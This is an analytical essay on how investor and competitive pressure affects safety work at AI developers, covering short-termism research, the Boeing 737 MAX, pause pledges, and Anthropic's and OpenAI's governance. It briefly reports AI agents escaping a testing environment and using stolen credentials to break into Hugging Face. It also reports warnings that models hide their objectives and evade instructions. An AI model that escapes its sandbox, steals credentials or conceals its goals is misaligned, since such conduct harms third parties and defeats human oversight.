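Research on other samples is mixed. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety in American coal mines deteriorated under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Both effects could be real. Analysts may make managers more careful in general, while managers are still tempted to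 cut corners in quarters when a forecast is just within reach.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Injury statistics cover frequent, mostly minor accidents. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented example of a rare disaster because investigators obtained the company's internal messages. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing had designed MCAS to act on only one.

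In their final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the majority staff of the US House of Representatives' transport committee concluded that great financial pressure to compete with the new Airbus A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs, hold to its schedule and avoid slowing production. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave it a reason to play down anything that might make regulators require the training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, activated in a simulator. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration.

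In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The Justice Department said that Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor". But according to the settlement, two technical pilots deceived the regulator, and senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. Indonesian investigators also identified failures in maintenance and in the crew's response.

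Short-termism explains only part of this case. Boeing estimated in January 2020 that grounding the aircraft would cost it more than $18 billion, so its shareholders would have been much better off paying for a second sensor input and the training. The harm to passengers therefore isn't enough to explain the decision, because Boeing hurt itself as well. But the pressure that the committee described came largely from competition with Airbus, which Boeing would have faced even if it were unlisted. The discount also came from a customer that wanted less training. Customers often pay for safety, but this one had a financial interest in avoiding the training.

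### The sceptics' case

Steven Kaplan, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, points out that people have accused American companies of short-termism for decades. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, Kaplan (2018) argues that companies that had neglected their future since about 1980 should have become less profitable by now, but finds no such decline. Venture capital and private equity funds should also have earned unusually good returns by taking up the long-term projects that listed companies had passed over, but Kaplan finds little long-term evidence of that either.

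Critics often cite the cash that companies return to shareholders by buying back their own shares. Kaplan replies that many companies raise new money at the same time. Payouts minus this new money come to only about 20% of after-tax profit.

In *Looking for the Economy‐Wide Effects of Stock Market Short‐Termism*, Mark Roe (2021) of Harvard Law School makes a similar argument about investment. He accepts that American companies' spending on equipment and other physical assets has fallen since the late 1970s, while buybacks have risen. But corporate R&D has grown faster than the economy, which is hard to reconcile with investors being unwilling to wait for returns. Roe argues that one can at most ask whether R&D is growing fast enough.

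The AI industry looks like strong evidence for this view. Anthropic is unprofitable, yet investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. If they want a return of 10% a year and expect no dividends for a decade, Anthropic must be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years. If similar companies sell for 20 times their annual profit by then, it will need to earn about $195 billion a year. Investors who buy shares on those terms are clearly willing to pay for distant profits.

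Stock markets will therefore fund slow projects in AI, but the valuations don't show that they will fund safety. Safety work is harder for investors to see than a data centre, and a high valuation may make managers more anxious to avoid delay. If investors lower their forecast of a company's growth from 40% to 35% a year for ten years, they expect it to be about 30% smaller at the end than they did before. A postponed model could prompt a revision like that even among very patient investors. Investors may also be too optimistic, in which case the high prices reflect enthusiasm more than foresight.

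Kaplan's test is also limited when applied to safety, because a company that leaves other people to bear the harm from accidents will be more profitable than one that pays to prevent them, at least until something goes wrong. Healthy profits are therefore good evidence that companies have not neglected their own future, but they don't show whether companies have neglected other people's safety. Roe would probably not object to this, since *Missing the Target* argues that distorted time horizons are not the main cause of many of the problems blamed on them, and that lengthening those horizons would therefore not solve those problems.

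### Which findings apply to AI developers

The studies of quarterly profit targets apply least to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose investors already expect losses. Two of the 20 companies that Graham and colleagues interviewed had stopped giving analysts earnings guidance, and both had been losing money for several quarters. But in the survey, about 71% of unprofitable companies said they would delay a worthwhile project to meet an earnings target, compared with 51% of profitable ones. An AI developer is more likely to pursue revenue growth than an earnings target, and none of these studies tests whether companies cut safety to increase revenue. The heavier workloads that Caskey and Ozel found do have a clear parallel in a safety team with less time to test a model before its release date.

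Alphabet and Meta are profitable and have analysts' forecasts to meet, but their founders control the shareholder votes. It is unclear whether that helps. Bernstein found a smaller loss of novelty where the chief executive also chaired the board. But in the survey by Graham and colleagues, companies whose insiders owned many of the shares were about as ready as others to reject the worthwhile project. Founders whom nobody can dismiss may still want a high share price, since they pay staff in shares and own many themselves.

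The companies Bernstein studied probably resemble Anthropic most, because they were technology companies that were going public, although most were tiny by comparison and the data end in 2003. Alignment research that may take years to produce anything useful is closer to the ambitious work that declined than to the routine work that continued. Anthropic could also lose inventors, possibly including some of its best safety researchers. Andrews suggests that many inventors leave because a listing makes them rich overnight, and Anthropic's staff hold shares worth about $44 million each on average.

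The injury studies are harder to apply to AI. Their effects are moderate, around 10% to 15%, but the neglect of catastrophic risks could be a different size. Workplace injuries happen every week and employers pay for some of the harm, so a manager who cuts safety too deeply soon finds out. The neglect could be worse at an AI developer, which may get no warning after skipping a test for biological misuse, and most of the victims would be people outside the company. It could also be smaller, because a single accident could destroy an AI company, whereas one worker's back injury does not threaten a supermarket chain.

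A developer that stays off the stock market but needs outside money, as OpenAI does, faces the same pressures. A company that must soon sell new shares has to worry about its current valuation, whether it sells them on an exchange or to a few large funds.

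## What has commercial pressure done to safety work at AI companies?

AI companies now have a record of their own, so there is less need to infer their behaviour from that of coal mines and aircraft makers. That record includes broken promises and some expensive precautions. Any single decision has at least four possible explanations: the company wanted the money, feared that a rival would get ahead, believed that a precaution was unnecessary, or made a mistake.

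These explanations predict different behaviour. A company that cuts safety work only because of pressure from rivals should welcome a rule that binds them all, but one that cuts it to save money should oppose the rule. A company that acted on an honest belief should be able to show the evidence it had at the time. Honest mistakes should sometimes lead to too much caution, so it would be suspicious if a company's errors all saved it time or money.

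### What companies spend

Safety budgets would be the most direct evidence, but developers rarely publish them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but gives no number.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that, according to people familiar with the team's work, the team never came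 close to receiving its 20% and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

OpenAI may have fallen short by mistake, having made the promise before it knew how many chips ChatGPT's users would need. Office politics may also have played a part, since Sutskever had joined the board's short-lived attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's allocation records could probably settle the question. If the chips the team asked for went to serving customers, the likelier motive is revenue. If they went to training the next model, it is competition with other AI companies. If every research group was short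 of chips, OpenAI had probably promised too much.

Counts of research papers are another rough measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide, including work at universities. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or none on certain topics, such as the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and expected companies to have little incentive to fill those gaps. This fits the theory that companies mainly neglect work whose benefits go to others. But both counts are old, and each paper counts the same whether it took one person a month or a large team a year.

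The most specific recent figures are about staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 staff, but *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) explains that they come from teams that work on pushing the frontier, so capabilities research is losing more than 2% of its staff. The figures don't include how many people worked on safety before the move.

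### Less time for testing

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, *Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had about six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

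Criddle's sources blamed competition for the shorter tests, while OpenAI's reply implies that it considered them good enough. Someone could check this by running the longer tests on a model that OpenAI had already released. If the longer tests found serious problems that the shorter ones had missed, automation would not adequately explain the reduction in testing time.

Other developers have also rushed out models before publishing their safety documentation. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one the following month. Outsiders therefore could not check the companies' safety tests before the public began using the models, though late documentation doesn't prove that either company skipped its tests. Google had no urgent need for money, so dependence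 on investors can't fully explain the rush.

### Promises to pause

Several developers have published policies saying what they would do if their models became dangerous. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic revised the policy in 2026. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, says Anthropic had promised to pause unilaterally once its models crossed certain thresholds, but will now only consider pausing if its competitors do too.

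In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Krishan writes that Google DeepMind and Meta had both pledged to pause unilaterally, then withdrew the pledge entirely.

Anthropic defended its revision by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It was citing competition as its reason, and the pattern across companies supports that explanation. Google and Meta can fund a delay from advertising income, yet they weakened their pledges more than Anthropic and OpenAI, which need outside investors. One would expect the opposite if dependence on investors had been the main cause. But Google and Meta also hope to profit from AI, so this doesn't rule out profit as a motive.

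A promise to pause if others do could still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such restraint works as long as each firm can see what the other is doing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the companies' calls for a coordinated pause lacked a defined trigger and a referee, and that nobody was willing to move first.

Calls for a slowdown have become common. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* that when Amodei asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. A slowdown would make Nvidia's hardware less urgent to buy, while the AI companies would all slow down together. Both responses fit the executives' commercial interests, although the executives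 may also be sincere.

Profit is a more natural explanation for the companies' changes in military policy. Krishan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, and that all four took up defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026. Defence contracts bring in revenue directly. But Anthropic gave up a contract in February 2026 rather than accept the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models.

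### Dismissals and resignations

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The background is a July incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

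Korbak was told the dismissal was for how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to a letter from the three, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not described the violations in detail.

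Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. It would help to know what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI punishes similar breaches by people who deal with investors or customers. Even if OpenAI was within its rights, the dismissals may have done some damage. The researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about them has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and outside evaluators learn less from staff who are afraid to talk.

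Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, which makes models more capable, rather than on safety. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low, but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

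This makes it less likely that Anthropic, at least, is moving fast because its experts think future AI will be harmless. Coxon blamed rivalry, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. Amodei (2026) offers a more favourable version of this explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely.

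Resignations are not new, and they are an unreliable measure of how a company behaves because satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes researchers leaving both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week that month.

Success may also change a company by changing who works there. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. This can happen without anyone deciding to cut safety, because a company that hires thousands of people to meet demand will end up with many who came for reasons other than safety. Anthropic says it remains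 true to its vision of putting safety and people at the centre.

### When Anthropic held back

Anthropic has also made choices that appear to have cost it money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes a list of nine such decisions that Amodei gave in reply to a critic in October 2026. The best-documented one concerns the Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic had them in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few organisations that were using the models to strengthen cyber defences. Amodei said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the four-month delay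 had taken up about half of the time before a competitor caught up.

Amodei also lists safeguards against biological weapons that are strict enough for competitors to use them as a selling point against Anthropic, the kind of public-good safety that the theory expects companies to neglect. But Amodei chose the examples, and a list of sacrifices omits the occasions when the company decided against making one. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite the near-term cost and sometimes does not. At other times, outside pressure leaves the company no choice, as in June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days.

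The six-week delay to pretraining, from November 2026 to January 2027, came with two other measures. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Customers can still buy the existing models, so the company keeps its current income but gives up some future growth.

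Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project ran the measures through their forecasting model and found that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Each week of delay to the training run therefore postpones dangerous capabilities by less than about half a day.

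The 14-day wait has more effect if Anthropic maintains it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and 37 days is about a tenth of one year.

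Olle Häggström considers Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate and gets a similar result from simple arithmetic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six waits of 14 days total at most 84 days.

These estimates are good evidence that Anthropic's measures are far too small to count as pacing. The delay may still be worthwhile, since Anthropic's stated aim was better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. If six weeks of security work prevented a single theft, it could be worth much more than two or three days. The delay could also be expensive for Anthropic, which may lose six weeks of sales from its next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as early as before.

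One commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether Anthropic had really sacrificed anything, asking if it had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Independent evaluators now work inside Anthropic, and they could compare its plans for November with how it actually used its chips.

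The stock market's response is also ambiguous. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when trading opened after the announcement, although Tallarita and other experts had warned that such decisions might hurt the price. Perhaps investors value caution, in which case the profit motive favoured the delay. But they may have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, or to the hint that its next model would be very powerful.

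Anthropic had selfish reasons to act besides protecting its model weights from theft, including growing criticism. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that pressure on the whole industry had grown after several AI models appeared to evade human instructions.

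A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but notes that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices partly because they want the job. Either way, recruitment gives a profit-seeking company more reason to be visibly responsible than to do safety work that applicants never hear about.

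January will provide a better test, because Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. If it does so while a competitor releases a stronger model, neither profit nor rivalry will plausibly explain the decision. If it starts training on schedule without showing that it met its higher standard, the sceptics will have a stronger case. The delay already complicates the story of weakened promises, because Anthropic slowed down on its own only months after making its promise to pause conditional on its competitors' actions.

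### What outside scorecards measure

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. Seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using the American university scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0. This table shows the overall results and the grades for companies' safety policies and for "existential safety", which covers the danger of losing control of AI.

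| Developer | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Overall grade (July 2026) | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
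| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four saw their grades fall and only Meta improved. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes don't fit a simple race to the top, in which one would expect the grades below Anthropic's to rise. They don't fit a simple race to the bottom either, because one would expect Anthropic's grade to fall, and it stayed the same.

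The index has two weaknesses as a measure of safety work. First, it depends heavily on what companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators cover information sharing alone, so a developer that did careful work but published little would score badly. This may make the Chinese companies look worse than they are. Second, the index relies heavily on judgement, and the organisation behind it has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023. But bias is unlikely to explain the lowest grades, because Hubinger said much the same about superintelligence while working at the company with the highest score.

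Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that tests models instead of companies, so it doesn't rely on companies' promises. The index combines four public tests with a new one to measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including when users try to trick it, while still answering harmless ones. Customers can notice much of this, particularly when a model refuses something harmless, so companies have a commercial reason to score well. But a developer could rank first without having spent anything on the problem that worries Hubinger.

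Money alone doesn't explain the ranking. Alphabet and Meta are both rich, profitable and controlled by their founders, yet Google DeepMind scores 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the top three may do better because they are American, or because they are the richest companies that have worked on AI the longest, and declined to guess which. The index can't show how much of the poor performance comes from seeking profit, because all nine developers are companies, with no public laboratory for comparison.

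## Can a company's charter protect safety from its investors?

All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index seek profit, but their investors' power over them varies widely. A company's charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights, can limit what investors may demand. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their charters to protect a public mission, whereas Google's and Meta's charters only keep their founders in charge.

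### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The directors of an ordinary American company answer to its shareholders, who can elect them, dismiss them and sue them. Ortutay gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. Even if Twitter's directors had thought that Elon Musk would run the platform unfairly, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought Twitter was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interests.

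Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Delaware law obliges directors to weigh these interests but does not fix the weights, so it allows them to sacrifice profit but never requires them to. For example, a board considering a profitable model that carries a small risk of disaster may release it because the benefits seem larger, or hold it back for a year and lose the revenue. Both decisions are lawful if the directors are well informed, have no personal stake in the outcome, and do not choose something that nobody of sound judgment would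 approve.

Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit properly. In a listed company, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's flotation price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. If a terrorist used an AI model to injure someone, the victim might sue the developer over the injury, but could not sue its directors for giving public safety too little weight. The other obligations are light. The company must report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, and unless its charter requires more, the board and a simple majority of shareholder votes can turn it back into an ordinary company.

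Many critics doubt that a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity can restrain anyone. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its own success, and Kreps said people in Silicon Valley often sincerely believe that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. A director who expects AI to cure cancer can use this purpose to argue against delay, since people die every month they wait for a cure, while a director who fears losing control of AI can use it to argue for stopping. A court would have little basis for overruling either of them.

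A more precise purpose would be easier to enforce, but it might become outdated. If Anthropic's charter had listed the dangerous capabilities that worried people in 2021, it would probably have omitted some that matter now. The practical alternative is to leave the purpose vague and choose carefully who interprets it. Anthropic took this view in 2023, saying that public benefit status gives directors legal latitude but does not make them accountable to the public or change their incentives. It had therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

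### Who controls Anthropic

Lichtenberg (2026) describes each of Anthropic's five share classes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Two of the classes consist of a single share each.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
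| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. Class F and Class A shareholders together elect the other three directors, so the founders decide who gets those seats. Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, hold two of those three seats. The board chooses and supervises the chief executive, so the trust could in principle replace Anthropic's management by replacing directors. But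 *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design, explain that the trustees can request any information they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. In October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from that group, and he served with the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a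 good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members could still take expert advice, but they may find it harder to contradict Anthropic's researchers about whether a model is safe.

The founders vote their Class F share as a group, and any four of the seven can decide how to use it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, the founders can give away 98% of their Anthropic stock and keep this voting power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the flotation price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that. These donations could reduce the founders' personal interest in profit without reducing their control.

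The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three on the board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' special shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. So whether the trust can defy the founders may depend on employees, who own a great deal of Anthropic stock.

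The trust also needs to fill all its seats to have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and that under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei, as chief executive, would normally have had the casting vote.

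Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board candidates. Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles nominations and governance. In October, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, held seats that the trust fills.

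### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, and its shares closed the next day at $88.91. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale held alongside it. Some buyers were also Anthropic's suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and the chip company Broadcom, which also offers Anthropic equipment financing, bought about $1 billion.

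That $117 billion should make Anthropic less dependent on its share price for a while, but it is only about 13% of the $900 billion the company has committed to spend. The rest must come from customers, lenders or new shares. Although a charter can stop investors from voting down a safety decision, it can't make anyone lend the company money afterwards.

About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warns that misaligned models could cause harm without human involvement, and that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, which may make alignment harder to measure. It also warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research, which its models increasingly carry out. Anthropic says the whole insurance industry may be too small to cover a catastrophe.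 If so, insurance cannot solve the judgment-proof problem, and the victims would bear most of the loss.

Anthropic also tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". This goes further than a promise to avoid short-termism, since even patient investors could lose money. As an example of what it has given up, Anthropic says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That may have cost it revenue, but it also let the company concentrate on its most successful products.

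Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves against investors who might later claim they were misled, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, its business plan centres on having AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

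In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. But the fund is meant for things like large donations and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, while Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company because it also has commercial value. The fund's value rises with the share price, so it gives nobody a reason to want slower growth.

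### If a delay made the share price fall

Suppose that Anthropic has a new model that customers want, and its safety team asks for three more months of testing. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes one exception. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' AI makes the danger unavoidable, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trustees can therefore directly veto the argument that a company in a race would be most tempted to use.

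Suppose the board orders the delay and the shares fall by 20%, wiping out about $300 billion in market value. Public shareholders would like to replace the directors, but they can't. The trust elects four of them, and the founders, with 50.1% of the votes, can decide the other three even if every other shareholder votes against them.

A shareholder with $2 million of stock could instead sue, claiming that the directors balanced the interests wrongly, but would have to show that the decision was uninformed, self-interested or plainly unreasonable. The directors could point to the safety team's request and the warning in the prospectus. Investors who think the trustees have broken their own rules would find it much harder to sue. According to Sharma, an outside group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit, which would mean owning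 tens of billions of dollars of stock.

So the directors could go ahead with the delay, and disappointed investors could do little except sell. But the lower share price would hurt existing shareholders and staff. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 753 million shares at $66.40 instead of 602 million at $83. That is 25% more, and it would leave every existing shareholder with a smaller percentage of the company. The staff's estimated $232 billion of stock would lose about $46 billion, or nearly $9 million per employee on average. Some might leave for a rival, and those who stayed would hold the Class E votes that could help the founders overrule the trust.

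Sharma suggests that boards prepare for this by asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board's right to order a delay is of little use.

Suppose instead that the founders want to release the model and the trust's directors object. Those directors can outvote the founders' directors, and the trust can replace any of its own who give way. But if the founders and employees overrule the trust, the public has no further remedy, because the people the model endangers cannot vote or enforce the charter. Anthropic's structure therefore protects leaders who want to be careful much better than it restrains leaders who don't. The delay the company announced on 30 November tested neither the protection nor the restraint, since the shares rose and management chose the delay itself.

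### OpenAI's board and its foundation

OpenAI began with stronger legal protection for safety than Anthropic has now. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes a nonprofit parent with undisputed control of the business, caps on what investors and employees could earn, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. These protections did not work, which suggests that legal powers are not enough.

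The nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. It said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, and safety concerns reportedly played a part. Gioino recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026) that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

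The investors had no vote in these decisions. The board backed down because the staff could leave and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was ready to hire them. Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. But many also trusted him and thought the board had explained its decision badly. A board that clearly explained its safety concerns might have kept the support of more employees.

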